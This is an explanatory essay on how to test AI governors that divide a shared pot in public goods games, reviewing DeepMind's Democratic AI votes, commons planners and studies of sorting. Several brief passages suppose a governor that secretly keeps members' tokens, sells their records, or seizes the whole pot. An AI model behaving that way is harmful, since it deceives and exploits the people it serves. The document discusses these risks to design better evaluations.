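Reworded copies of one instruction are an easy test, because their mistakes should scatter around the same point. Companies that all profit from the same thing would share a bias, like the two providers that favour drug A. The researchers also compared language models with real respondents to opinion polls, and again a weighted mix of models generally matched people better than any single model. In simulated markets with up to six providers, adding a second provider usually brought a large improvement.

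### One set of rules for many people

The doctor is a single user with a single set of aims. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users who want different things. Its results depend heavily on whether a provider can treat each user differently.

Suppose each provider can change what it offers one user without changing what it offers anyone else. The paper assumes that each provider's aims are made up of separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's own aims are close to a weighted mix of the parts that concern her. In every equilibrium, each user then does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned AI that knew only what all the providers know. If she were doing badly, some provider could gain by improving its offer to her alone.

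A provider that must offer everyone the same model can't do this, and the result may be bad for all users. The paper proves this with an example, given here with numbers filled in. Two users each choose between guessing which of eleven answers is correct and playing safe. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and playing safe 0.1. A blind guess is worth about 0.09 on average, so a user who knows nothing plays safe.

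Both providers know the answer. The first gets ⅓ of a point if user 1 names it and ⅔ if user 2 plays safe, while the second has the same aims with the users swapped. If they could personalise their models, the first provider would help user 1, the second would help user 2, and both users would get 1. With one model for everyone, helping one user means helping the other too, so a provider would lose ⅔ of a point to gain ⅓. Both providers therefore reveal nothing, and each user gets 0.1.

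An AI governor is much closer to this case. It might set a different fine for each member, but they all share one pot, so what it does to one affects the rest.

Collina and colleagues do find conditions under which a common model works. Each provider's aims must be a positive mix of the users' aims, and there must be a policy that is best for every user at once. An adviser often has such a policy, which is to tell everyone everything it knows. A governor dividing a fixed pot of tokens doesn't, because an extra token for one member leaves one less for another. The condition on aims is also harder to meet. When the researchers tested both conditions on opinion polls, errors were about 40% larger for this stricter one.

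Newcomers can also destroy existing users' guarantees if each provider offers everyone a common model, though not if providers personalise. In the paper's example, a user's score falls from 1 point to ⅔ when a second user arrives, because the provider wants to keep the newcomer uninformed and can do so only by keeping both uninformed. In a test with free movement, newcomers may arrive every round.

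The most serious mismatch is the shared pot, since in both papers a user's result never depends on what other users do. The proofs rely on a provider being able to win a user by promising to serve her better. A governor with better rules can't make that promise on its own, because a member who moves to it may find herself among free riders, or with hardly anyone at all.

Providers in the model also fix their behaviour before users choose, whereas a governor might keep adjusting its rules throughout the game. For these reasons, the theorems support letting people choose among AI advisers more strongly than among AI governors. They still give an organiser reason to check whether the governors differ in their biases or all share the same one.

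### What even an ideal choice leaves out

Even if a test solved the practical problems, so that moving was free, everyone understood their own results, and nobody followed the crowd, some harms would still not show up in the share of people who choose each governor.

Harm to non-members is the clearest case. A defender of choice can reply that people care about others, and that some members will leave a governor that hurts outsiders. Seven of the twelve in the opening example would have left, but only if someone had told them about the harm. The defender can also reply that outsiders may join later, so a governor that competes for members has a reason to treat them well. That reason doesn't extend to people whom no governor would admit, or who will never hear of the game. The organiser can deal with this harm only by identifying the people at risk and recording what happens to them.

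Members may also be unable to see harm to themselves, though some hidden harms still affect their choices. If a governor secretly keeps 2 tokens of each member's share, a member's earnings fall from 32 to 30, and she can compare 30 with what a rival pays without knowing where the money went. But if the governor sells members' records to a company that will use them to charge higher prices next year, this year's earnings don't reflect the harm. A governor under pressure to attract members would have good reason to shift its costs onto them in ways that don't lower their current earnings.

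A good reply is to inform people. Once an auditor reports that a governor sells records, each member can give that fact as much weight as she likes, which keeps the main advantage of choice. But someone other than the members has to look for the harm first, and has to know roughly what to look for.

Conduct in rare emergencies is harder to measure. Suppose one governor always pays each member 32 tokens a round. A second pays 34, but in one round out of a hundred, on average, it does something that costs each member 500. Over the long run the second governor is worth only 29 tokens a round. But a thirty-round test has a 74% chance of ending before anything goes wrong, and everyone in such a test would be right, on the evidence they had, to prefer the second governor. A test would need about 300 rounds to have a 95% chance of including even one disaster.

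People who do see a disaster may still give it too little weight. Psychologists study this by having people choose repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one and learn from the results. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that when a risky option has an outcome with less than a 20% chance, people choose as if that outcome were rarer than it is. *Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging* gives two explanations. People may not have experienced the rare event often enough, and even if they have, the common outcomes are usually fresher in their minds.

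Showing members how people under the other governor are doing, as the 2006 experiment did, gives them more to learn from, but they still can't see a disaster that hasn't happened. The organiser could describe the risk, but people tend to give rare events too much weight when they read about them, so members might go from giving the disaster too little weight to giving it too much. The organiser would also need to know the odds already.

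A better reply is for the organiser to stage the emergency, for example by feeding both governors false reports about who has paid in or giving them an opportunity to seize the whole pot. Members would then see how each governor behaves in a rare situation before they choose again. This works only if the governors treat the staged emergency like a real one, and it covers only the emergencies the organiser thought of.

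Finally, a governor can attract nearly everyone even if all the governors on offer are bad, as a mediocre institution did in Valencia. In Nozick's framework, people who dislike every existing community can start another, but players in an experiment have to pick from a list somebody else drew up.

An organiser can improve the list by adding an option with no governor. In the Bonn experiment, the option without fines showed that many citizens preferred no enforcement when reports were unreliable. A choice between two kinds of enforcer would have hidden that preference. Letting members propose their own rules would improve the list further, but it would make the test longer and messier.

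Choosing among bad options still has some value. Cato Unbound's *Why Digital Exit Rights Are Not Enough* (2020) points out that roughly a third of the world's people live under authoritarian governments, and that emigration is probably the only political choice most of them will ever have. Someone who flees a brutal government for a merely corrupt one is better off, and her move is good evidence about which is worse, but it is no evidence that the corrupt one governs well.

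## AI governors that people have been asked to judge

The best-studied AI governor comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained it to divide the pot in a public goods game and then had people vote on it. It decides how much each player gets back, so it can punish a free rider by returning almost nothing, though it never fines anyone. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the wider effort to have AI design auctions, taxes and other economic rules.

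The game has four players and lasts ten rounds, with the usual multiplier of 1.6. One player receives 10 coins each round. The other three each receive the same smaller amount, except in some groups where everyone receives 10. The governor's competitors were three rules based on familiar ideas of fairness. Suppose the poorer players receive 4 coins each and pay in all of them, while the rich player pays in 5 of her 10. The pot then grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the three rules divide it like this:

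| Rule | Basis for each player's share | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares for all | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins paid in | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins paid in | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a weakness. Equal shares encourage free riding. The libertarian rule removes the temptation to free ride, since everyone gets back 1.6 times what they paid in, but it leaves the rich player far ahead. The liberal egalitarian rule rewards effort, but it may not reward the rich player enough. If the other three pay in everything, she ends the round with 8.8 coins if she does the same and 10 if she pays in nothing. When people played under this rule, the poorer players quickly learned to contribute, while the rich player's contributions stayed flat.

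### How DeepMind trained its governor

The researchers first collected data from about 4,000 people playing the game under various rules. They used it to train virtual players, neural networks that predict how much a person would contribute next, given what everyone has received and contributed so far.

The virtual players also needed a way to vote. In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much they got back relative to the coins they had been given. The researchers therefore set the probability that a virtual player votes for rule A over rule B at

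$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(R_A - R_B)}}$$

where *R<sub>A</sub>* is the player's total payout over ten rounds of rule A, divided by the coins the player receives each round, and *R<sub>B</sub>* is the same for rule B. A player who receives 4 coins a round, and would get back 4 more coins in total under rule A, votes for it with a probability of 80%.

Another neural network played the governor. Each round, it took in what every player had received and contributed, and produced the four shares of the pot. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that adjusts the network to raise its score. The score was its expected number of votes from the virtual players against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had beaten all the other hand-written rules in a simulated tournament. Training took about ten million simulated games. The researchers then froze the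 network, tested it on new people, and used the new data to improve the virtual players and retrain the network.

The finished governor mostly follows the liberal egalitarian rule, but it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of their coins. It has no memory of earlier rounds and treats all player positions alike, so it can't penalise someone for what they did in an earlier round or favour a particular player.

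### The vote

Each group first played ten rounds with equal shares, then ten under the governor and ten under a competing rule. Half the groups played under the competing rule first, so that practice or boredom would not favor either one. The screen called the two "referee A" and "referee B", and nobody explained how either worked. After the first ten rounds, before playing under either referee, players learned that they would later vote between the two.

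After the vote, the group played four more paid rounds, and each rule's chance of being used equaled its share of the votes. If three of the four players chose referee A, they had a 75% chance of playing under it. Each vote changed a rule's chance by 25 percentage points, whatever the others did, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less. This lottery gives each voter more reason to choose carefully than a majority vote does, although only four rounds depended on it.

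| Rival | Votes for DeepMind's governor |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian rule | 66.2% |
| Libertarian rule | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 54.5% |
| AI trained on perfectly selfish virtual players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 63.3% |

The result against human referees is from the preprint by Koster and colleagues. The journal version gives 62.4%.

These margins are modest compared with the 92.9% who ended up under sanctions in the 2006 experiment, where people had 30 chances to choose. It took 1,744 votes to establish the lead over the liberal egalitarian rule. A small test with only one round of voting can easily pick the wrong winner. If twelve people voted, each with a 54.5% chance of preferring the better governor, that governor would win a majority about 51% of the time, tie 21% and lose 27%.

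The human referees were 61 people who had played the game before. They trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. Their payouts to players tracked contributions less closely than the governor's did, and they rewarded poorer players too little for contributing most of what they had. The researchers delayed the governor's decisions so that it couldn't win by being faster, and it ended up slightly slower than the humans.

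The human referees trained for only an hour, compared with ten million simulated games for the AI, though Koster and colleagues point out that the humans also had a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair treatment. Players did not know which referee was a person, so they were voting on the referees' decisions. The researchers accept that players might have preferred a human if they had known.

### Where the governor lost

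The liberal egalitarian rule held its own when the rich player was much richer than the rest. Koster and colleagues give the governor's share of the vote at each level of inequality, along with the share that their virtual players had predicted:

| Coins per round for each poorer player | Real votes for the governor | Simulated votes for the governor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43.5% | 51.3% |
| 4 | 51.8% | 51.0% |
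| 6 | 58.2% | 51.6% |
| 8 | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| 10 (no inequality) | 64.5% | 51.9% |

The researchers combine the first two rows into a single figure of 47.4%, which is too close to half to show which rule was more popular. In the most unequal groups alone, the governor fell further behind. The simulated votes don't show this, because they barely change from row to row, while the real votes range over 21 points. The virtual players were good enough to train a popular governor, but an organiser who relied on them would have expected it to win everywhere.

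### What the voters rewarded

People mostly voted in their own interest. Across all four computer-made rivals, only the payout a person had received relative to their own coins consistently predicted their vote. The group's total contribution made no reliable difference once the analysis accounted for the voter's own payout. In a questionnaire after the vote, people said which referee was fairer, more predictable and better for everyone. All of these answers were related to how they had voted, but the strongest predictor by far was which referee they thought would be better for them individually.

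A vote share of this kind therefore mainly measures members' own earnings, which an organiser can read from the payment records. It also reflects something else, since the governor won more votes against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules than payouts and contributions could explain. But people who vote on their own payouts are unlikely to notice when a governor harms somebody else, let alone punish it.

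Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a governor trained to win majorities may benefit most people while harming the rest. They are less concerned about this in their game because the poorer players outnumber the rich one, as in most societies. They suggest adding protection for minorities to the training goal.

In unequal groups, the governor trained on selfish virtual players paid most of the pot to the three poorer players and little to the rich one. Human players in the rich position soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less, including the poorer players.

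The rich player could fight back because she had 10 coins and the others had 4 each, so she controlled 45% of what the group could contribute. If three players had 10 coins and the fourth had 2, the fourth would control only 6%, and a governor could neglect that player and lose almost nothing in votes or earnings. DeepMind didn't test groups like this.

The researchers also say their results do not support "AI government", in which AI systems make policy without human involvement. They want AI to suggest rules and elected people to decide whether to adopt them. In their preprint, they add that people keep some control by choosing the rivals an AI must beat. The proposed test of AI governors goes further, because it treats popularity as a reason to trust the governor itself.

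### A planner that earned more and pleased less

DeepMind later trained a governor that was rewarded for the players' total earnings, without regard to votes (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*). Four players share a field of 200 flowers. Each round, a manager hands out flowers, and the players decide how many to keep as coins and how many to return. Every flower returned becomes 1.4 flowers, up to 200 in the field. The game ends if the field is empty.

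A group that returns 1/1.4 of its flowers, or 71%, keeps the field at the same size, so its members can go on taking 29% indefinitely. A player who takes more than that benefits at the others' expense. When the manager gave everyone equal amounts, players took too much, and only 5% of games reached the fortieth and last round with all four players still taking part. When it gave flowers in proportion to what each player had last returned, 60% of games lasted to the end, but never with all four players. A player who returned nothing even once received nothing afterwards, so they could never return anything again.

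The AI planner earned players about 150% more than this proportional rule. It usually cut off free riders for one to five rounds and then tempted them back with a generous offer. It also shared the flowers more equally when the field was full. The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitates this last habit. With *R* flowers in the field, player *i* receives

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

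where *c<sub>i</sub>* is what the player returned in the previous round. With a full field, *w* is 1 and everyone gets the same. At 190 flowers it has already dropped to 0.32, and at 180 to 0.10, so below that the rule hands out flowers almost entirely in proportion to what people returned.

In one experiment, players earned about the same in total under the planner as under the simple rule. In the next, which used a retrained planner and 80 groups under each manager, players earned more under the planner. Earnings were more equal under the simple rule in both experiments. Players rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again.

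Each group played under only one manager and then rated that manager on a five-point scale, so nobody chose between the two. Nothing depended on the answers. The "preference" is the difference between the groups' average ratings. It is a stated preference, and weaker evidence about choice than the votes in the 2022 study.

### Why players preferred the simple rule

Greater equality could explain the ratings even if players cared only about their own money. Suppose a group earns 100 coins under the planner, split 45, 22, 18 and 15, and 92 coins under the simple rule, split equally at 23 each. Three of the four members are better off under the simple rule. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, includes simulations in which the researchers also rewarded the planner for equality. The more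 weight they gave to equality, the less the players earned in total. Testing those planners with real people would show whether ratings rise as the gap between players' earnings narrows.

Players may also have found the planner's decisions hard to understand. According to the same preprint, the planner sometimes cut off players who had just returned a sizeable amount, which the simple rule tended not to do. Such a player could reasonably feel that the planner had punished her for cooperating. In the Bonn experiment, punishment of contributors drove people away from an institution.

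A third explanation is that Koster and colleagues told players more about the simple rule. They described how it would respond to a full field and to an empty one. Players under the planner learned only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible, a message the researchers deliberately kept less informative. Unsurprisingly, people found the simple rule easier to understand, and the fuller description may have raised its other ratings too.

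A good description doesn't seem to be enough to make a rule popular, though. In the first comparison, the proportional rule also came with a full description, and players still preferred the simple rule.

People's ratings of how easy it is to understand a governor are also hard to interpret. In the 2022 study, which didn't describe any of the rules to players, they called the AI governor more transparent and predictable than equal shares. Hardly any rule is more predictable than equal shares, so people may call a governor easy to understand partly because they like it.

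DeepMind's experiments don't settle which of these explanations is right. A further experiment could test each manager with both kinds of description, so that some groups under the planner learn its main habits and some groups under the simple rule learn only its goal. If the planner's ratings matched the simple rule's once people knew what to expect, the description would explain the gap. If they stayed low, equality or the planner's treatment of contributors would be a more likely explanation.

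Experience might also change people's opinions. In another experiment, groups played three games in a row, averaging about 27 rounds each. From the first game to the third, earnings rose under the planner but fell under the proportional rule, even though the researchers had told players under that rule exactly how much they could take without shrinking the field.

This experiment did not include the simple rule. The published ratings all come from people who had played only one game, so it is unclear whether people come to like the planner as they learn to do well under it. If they do, a test that collects ratings after one game would underrate a governor whose value becomes clear only after two or three.

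### Choosing between people and algorithms

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development has designed an experiment in which people choose who governs them. They first play a public goods game under a human or algorithmic manager that can fine them based on what they contribute. They then choose among institutions in which either a human or an algorithm has the sole power to punish.

The researchers followed DeepMind's method. They used data from two large pilot studies to train artificial contributors and an artificial manager that imitates how humans punish. They then trained an algorithm to punish in whatever way best serves the common good. The institute lists the project as ongoing and has described only simulation results, so the project does not yet show whether people choose the algorithm. Because participants start under only one kind of manager, their first choice will rest on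 experience of that kind and guesses about the other. In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), people who picked the algorithm did so before seeing it decide anything, so they had only guesses to go on.

In an experiment at Wuhan University, Bai, Wei and Xue (2023, *Endogenous AI-tocracy*) gave people a choice between an AI and no AI. They first had members of four-person groups score one another's contributions, and showed them the average scores as a public ranking. They then trained a machine learning model on these scores so that an AI could take over the scoring. In some groups the scores were only information, while in others a low score also reduced a player's earnings.

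New groups then voted on whether to adopt the AI's scores and voted again halfway through the 20 rounds. The computer picked one member at random and followed that person's vote, so an option with three votes out of four had a 75% chance of winning. DeepMind used the same lottery.

According to the summary in a later registration, *AI Empowerment or AI Replacement* (Bai, 2023), the AI's scores increased cooperation, and people became more willing to accept them as they gained experience or as cooperation in their group got worse. The summary gives no percentages, so it is unclear how large either effect was. The rise with experience matches the experiments on human institutions, where the share choosing the more cooperative option roughly doubled between the first opportunity and the last. The rise in failing groups is less clearly a sign of approval of the AI, because these people may simply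 have wanted a change.

The same registration describes a follow-up in which both options include the AI. People choose whether it scores everyone and imposes the penalties, or suggests scores and lets the members decide. This tests how much authority people want to give an AI whose judgement they already have access to, which a choice between an AI and no AI can't show. The registration was written before the sessions and contains no results.

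### Putting up with an AI

Other recent experiments show how people behave under an AI when they can't choose another. In *AI versus humans as authority figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026), 977 Americans watched 20 coins, each worth 10 cents, vanish from a screen at one per second. They could stop the loss at any time and keep what was left, but the rule was to wait for a signal, which came after 12 seconds. Obeying cost them $1.20 and helped nobody, and there was no penalty for disobeying. When the instructions said that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% obeyed, compared with 63.9% when they said that another person had chosen it.

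People obeyed a pointless rule from an AI about as readily as one from a human, so compliance with an AI governor doesn't show that its rules are good.

People may not put up much resistance to low pay from an AI manager either. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues had 382 people do production tasks in the video game Minecraft under human, AI or mixed management. The AI manager gave lower performance ratings and cut wages by 40%, yet the workers were no less motivated and felt no less fairly treated. The researchers attribute this to a weaker emotional response to being evaluated by an AI.

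None of these workers could switch managers, and some might have left if they could. But if people react less strongly to bad treatment from an AI, they may also be slower to leave it. This would favour an AI governor over a human one, regardless of how well it serves its members. A comparison between two AI governors would be fairer because both would benefit, but members might stay too long under the worse one.

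### No test of free movement yet

None of these experiments let people move freely between rival AI governors, and no published study appears to have done so. In the closest experiment, people tried two AI governors from DeepMind, its main one and the one trained on selfish virtual players, and then voted between them. But the same team built both governors for the same purpose, and each group stayed together and voted once.

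Some of the newest work uses simulated players instead of human participants. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) extend the shared-field problem to large networks, where each player belongs to several overlapping pools. Their planner raises cooperation to nearly 100%, and simpler rules can approximate it, as they can DeepMind's. Because the simulated players follow a fixed formula for copying more successful neighbours, the result is weak evidence of which planner people would choose.

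The votes in the 2022 study can't replace a test of whether people would move between governors, because a rule can win a vote and still fail to keep its members. Suppose one player has 10 coins, three others have 4 each, and everyone contributes all their coins. The liberal egalitarian rule gives each player 8.8 coins, while the libertarian rule gives the rich player 16 and the others 6.4 each. The liberal egalitarian rule wins by three votes to one, and the rich player has to accept the result.

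If people could move, she would take her 10 coins and leave for the libertarian rule. The three who stayed would have a pot of 12 coins, which would grow to 19.2 and give them 6.4 each, the same as they would have received under the libertarian rule. The rule they voted for would no longer earn them anything extra, even though it hadn't changed.

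## Sorting: when people choose the members and not the governor

A governor can look better than its rival only because of who has joined it, just as a rule can lose its advantage when one member leaves.

Suppose governors A and B have identical rules. Neither fines anyone or pays bonuses, and both share the pot equally with the usual multiplier of 1.6. Six of the twelve players are generous and pay in 16 of their 20 tokens every round, wherever they live. The other six are cautious and pay in 4. Members who pay in *c* tokens on average earn 20 + 0.6*c* on average, so the governors' apparent results depend entirely on where the generous players gather:

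| Who lives where | Average earnings under A | Average earnings under B |
|---|---|---|
| Six generous players under A, six cautious players under B | 29.6 | 22.4 |
| Three of each under both | 26 | 26 |

Sorting alone produced the gap of 7.2 tokens in the first row, and the governors had no part in it. That is about three quarters of the gap in the last round of the 2006 experiment, when players with sanctions earned about 9.5 tokens more than players without them. The 2006 gap wasn't due to sorting alone, because most newcomers contributed more as soon as they joined the group with sanctions. But an organiser who saw only the earnings could not have known that.

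### Cooperators leave and free riders follow

In a group of three generous and three cautious players, each generous player earns 20 tokens a round and each cautious player earns 32. The generous players can each raise their earnings to 29.6 by forming their own group. A cautious player who then joins them earns 38.9, compared with 22.4 in a group of only cautious players, and reduces each generous player's earnings to 26.9. As more cautious players join, the generous players have more reason to leave again.

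In *Mobility and Cooperation*, Ehrhart and Keser (1999) observed sorting among 90 students in Karlsruhe, who played 30 rounds in ten populations of nine. Each population began as three groups of three, and every group had the same rules. Before each round after the first, players could stay, join another group or start a new one. Moving cost a player half of what they would earn by keeping all their tokens for a round, yet each population averaged about 41 moves.

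Groups with high contributions attracted new members, but contributions then fell and people left. Cooperative players moved no more often than the others, but they tended to leave larger groups for smaller ones. Less cooperative players tended to join groups that had already grown, and then contributed less than the existing members had. In 21 of the 32 new groups that players founded, the founder contributed everything while still alone, when nobody else could benefit. Ehrhart and Keser interpret this as a signal to other cooperators.

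If someone had called these groups "governors" and stopped the game, the apparent winner might have been different from the one a few rounds later.

People also avoid free riders who don't reduce their earnings. In *Community dynamics in the lab* (Robbett 2016), players moved among six locations for 65 rounds. Some earned a lot from the pot and others earned little, and the low earners kept following the high earners. People moved less in sessions where crowding didn't reduce what the high earners got from the pot than in sessions where it did, but the high earners still left when low contributors arrived. Robbett suggests that they left partly because they were unwilling to provide for people who gave nothing. Members could leave an AI governor for the same reason, even if its rules are good and their own earnings are safe.

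Making it easier to move doesn't solve this. In *Mobile Social Dilemmas in an Experiment*, it sped up the cycle but left cooperation at the same level. If people can move freely in a test, the share choosing each governor may therefore swing quickly, and an average over many rounds will be more informative than the count in the last round.

### Volunteers and conscripts

Fehr and Williams (2018), in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, measured how much sorting helps an institution. In Zurich, 128 people played five rounds without punishment and then spent 20 rounds choosing among four institutions. Most of them soon settled in the two where members first announced a standard.

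Another 128 people had no choice. The computer gave each of them the path of one chooser, so if a chooser moved in round three, her counterpart did too. Both halves of the experiment therefore had the same group sizes and moves, but only the choosers had sorted themselves.

The people who first joined the two popular institutions had been more generous in the five opening rounds than those who first chose no punishment. They contributed about 90% of their tokens from the start. For about twelve rounds, choosers cooperated more and earned more than people the computer had assigned to the same institutions, but then the difference disappeared. Anyone who stopped the test after ten rounds would have credited the institutions with a head start that came largely from their members. Over the full 20 rounds, the institutions also worked for people who hadn't chosen them.

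Sorting also affected the standards groups set. In the first five rounds, more than 80% of the choosers under peer punishment wanted everyone to contribute at least 18 of their 20 tokens, compared with only about 30% of the assigned players. An AI governor that asks its members what the standard should be could look demanding and effective simply because generous people had joined it.

Some of the choosers' advantage may have had other causes. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015) point out in *Entry or Exit?* that voluntary groups can do well because people select their partners when they join, or because members can threaten to leave if others free ride. The assigned players in Zurich could not select their partners or threaten to leave.

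For some institutions, the advantage from sorting seems to last. In *On cooperation in open communities*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2014) also compared choosers with assigned players, and concluded that self-selection can greatly help a community succeed. According to Fehr and Williams, the assigned groups in that study never contributed more than 60% of their tokens under peer punishment, while choosers reached a stable 90% or more after ten rounds. An AI governor that works well for volunteers might therefore do much worse if an employer or a city imposed it on everybody.

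The evidence is mixed. In *Endogenous Sanctioning Institutions and Migration Patterns*, Cobo-Reyes, Katz and Meraglia ran 25 sessions in which ten people could move between a group without fines and a group with automatic ones. Members of the group with fines paid 15 of their 50 tokens every round and were fined 80% of whatever they didn't put into the pot. By the last five rounds, almost eight of the ten people were in the group with fines.

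The first people to move there had just contributed 24.4 tokens on average, compared with 20.2 for those who stayed behind, but the difference was not statistically significant. This may be because a fine of 80% makes contributing worthwhile for almost anyone, so members don't need generous neighbours. If so, sorting may matter less for AI governors with strict automatic fines than for those that depend on members' goodwill.

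### What New York parents chose

The closest evidence from outside the laboratory is about schools. A school can have good results because it teaches well or because it enrols pupils who would do well anywhere, much as a group under an AI governor can do well because the governor's rules are good or because the members are generous.

*Do Parents Value School Effectiveness?* (Abdulkadiroǧlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 250,000 applicants to New York City's public high schools. Families ranked up to 12 programmes, and the city's matching procedure gave most of them no reason to misstate their preferences. The paper split each school's average result into peer quality and effectiveness. Peer quality is the part that comes from the school's pupils, judging by their earlier test scores, backgrounds and preferences. Effectiveness is how much the school improves an average pupil's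 results.

They then estimated how much more popular a school is when it is one standard deviation better on either measure. (A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical school is from the average.) For maths results, the changes in popularity, also in standard deviations, were as follows:

| | Looking at one measure at a time | Taking both into account |
|---|---|---|
| Better peer quality | +0.41 | +0.44 |
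| Greater effectiveness | +0.22 | −0.05 |

The −0.05 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Popular schools taught better on average, but only because effective schools tended to have stronger pupils. Between two schools with similar pupils, parents didn't favour the more effective one. This was true of richer and poorer families, and of pupils with high and low earlier scores. Results for other outcomes were mixed. With peer quality taken into account, a school's popularity rose slightly with its effect on college attendance (+0.13) and fell with its effect on high school graduation (−0.17).

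The parents may still have been choosing sensibly. The city's reports at the time listed test scores but not how much pupils had improved, and good classmates are a reasonable clue to good teaching. Parents may also want good classmates for their own sake. But four years of applicants showed no sign of learning, and the average first choice raised a pupil's maths score by only 0.07 standard deviations. It would have raised it by 0.43 if parents had ranked schools by their effect on maths scores.

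People choosing among AI governors have an advantage over these parents because they can try a governor for a round and leave. But the earnings they see depend on both the rules and the members, just as a school's average score depends on both the school and its pupils. They also have a stronger reason than the parents to choose a governor for its members, because those members' tokens go directly into a shared pot.

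### When sorting is the benefit

Economists had doubted that communities could provide the right amount of a public good, because nobody has a reason to reveal how much it is worth to them. In 1956 Charles Tiebout proposed sorting as a solution. If local communities offer different services and taxes, residents who know what each one offers and can move freely will reveal what they want by where they live. Robbett notes that Tiebout even included the wish for "nice" neighbours among their reasons for moving. On this view, choosing a governor because of who its members are isn't a mistake.

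Suppose six of the twelve players are keen on what the pot pays for, and six are lukewarm. When everyone in a group pays in the same amount, each token paid in is worth 1.6 to a keen player and 0.8 to a lukewarm one. Governor A makes everyone pay in all 20 of their tokens, and governor B collects nothing.

| | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|
| A keen player gets | 32 | 20 |
| A lukewarm player gets | 16 | 20 |

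With free movement, the keen players live under A and the lukewarm ones under B, and the twelve together get 312 tokens' worth. They would get 288 if they all lived under A and 240 if they all lived under B. Members of A do 12 tokens better than members of B, but B's members would each lose 4 tokens by moving to A. A choice share of 50% here means that each governor suits half the people, not that the two governors are equally good. If nine of the twelve were keen, A's share would rise to 75% without any improvement in its rules.

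Cobo-Reyes and colleagues built a difference of this kind into their experiment by letting players earn more from the pot in the group where they had started. In another 25 sessions, where both groups could vote for fines, about 83% of players were in their original group in any given round, compared with 73% when only one group had fines. Players' choices reflected which group suited them as well as which rules worked.

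People can sort themselves into like-minded communities and still end up with poor rules. In Robbett (2014), *Local Institutions and the Dynamics of Community Sorting*, when everyone in a community had to pay the same tax, people formed stable communities with similar preferences but often failed to get the amount of the public good that suited them best.

The New York study also tested whether pupils went to schools that were especially good for pupils like them, and found that they didn't. After accounting for peer quality and overall effectiveness, schools were slightly less popular with the kinds of pupil they helped most in maths. So pupils were heavily sorted, but without the benefit Tiebout expected, at least in maths results. Parents did prefer safer schools and better-qualified teachers, so their choices may have suited them in other ways.

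An organiser can distinguish a good fit from a better governor by looking at how both kinds of people do under both governors, in equally mixed company:

| | People who usually choose A do better under | People who usually choose B do better under |
|---|---|---|
| The rules make no difference | Neither | Neither |
| Each governor suits its own members | A | B |
| A is better for everyone | A | A |

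This comparison is impossible if the two kinds of people never live under the same governor, because nobody knows how B's members would do under A. It also fails if people care mainly about who the other members are, since mixing the groups removes what they chose.

### Signs of sorting in the data

A useful first check is the average for the whole population, because rearranging people can't raise it unless somebody's behaviour changes. In the example with identical governors, the twelve players earn 26 tokens on average whether they are sorted or mixed. In 2006 the average contribution of all 84 players rose from about 9 tokens in the first round to about 18 in the last, which sorting alone could not have produced. But a rising average doesn't prove that the rules caused the change, because some people give more when those around them do.

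The next step is to check whether people change their behavior when they move. If a player who contributed 4 tokens under B still contributes 4 under A, she has brought her habits with her. A jump to 16 suggests that A's rules or its members have influenced her. In the Zurich experiment, about 70% of low contributors became high contributors as soon as they chose to join one of the two popular institutions. When the computer moved them there, only about 40% did. So even an immediate improvement can depend on who is already in the group and on whether the player chose to join it.

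Departures also help show whether people are reacting to the other members or to the governor. If a governor's most generous members leave soon after a wave of newcomers arrives, they are probably leaving because of the newcomers. If generous and cautious members leave at the same rate, the governor is a more likely cause.

### Measuring, reshuffling and drawing lots

The easiest remedy is to measure how much people contribute before they choose anything, and then compare members of A with members of B who started out equally generous. Fehr and Williams used five opening rounds for this. Cobo-Reyes and colleagues used one round and didn't tell players the result. Several rounds measure generosity more reliably, but they may also teach people to expect free riding before the test begins.

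The New York study suggests that such adjustments can work well. The city drew lots when applicants had equal claims to a place, so the researchers could check their estimates against what happened to winners and losers. Pupils gained only about 6 points in maths for every 10 that schools' raw averages predicted. The predictions were much more accurate after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores and background, with pupils gaining almost 10 points for every 10 predicted. The lotteries mostly moved pupils between schools of similar effectiveness, so the check could have missed smaller errors.

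An organiser can also periodically interrupt free choice by assigning everyone to a governor at random for a few rounds, so that players can see each governor with different members. But with only twelve players, chance often leaves the groups uneven. If six are generous and six cautious, a random division into two groups of six puts three of each in both groups only 43% of the time. A division with four of one kind and two of the other in each group is slightly more likely, and it creates a false gap of 2.4 tokens. It is safer to use the opening rounds to balance the groups deliberately.

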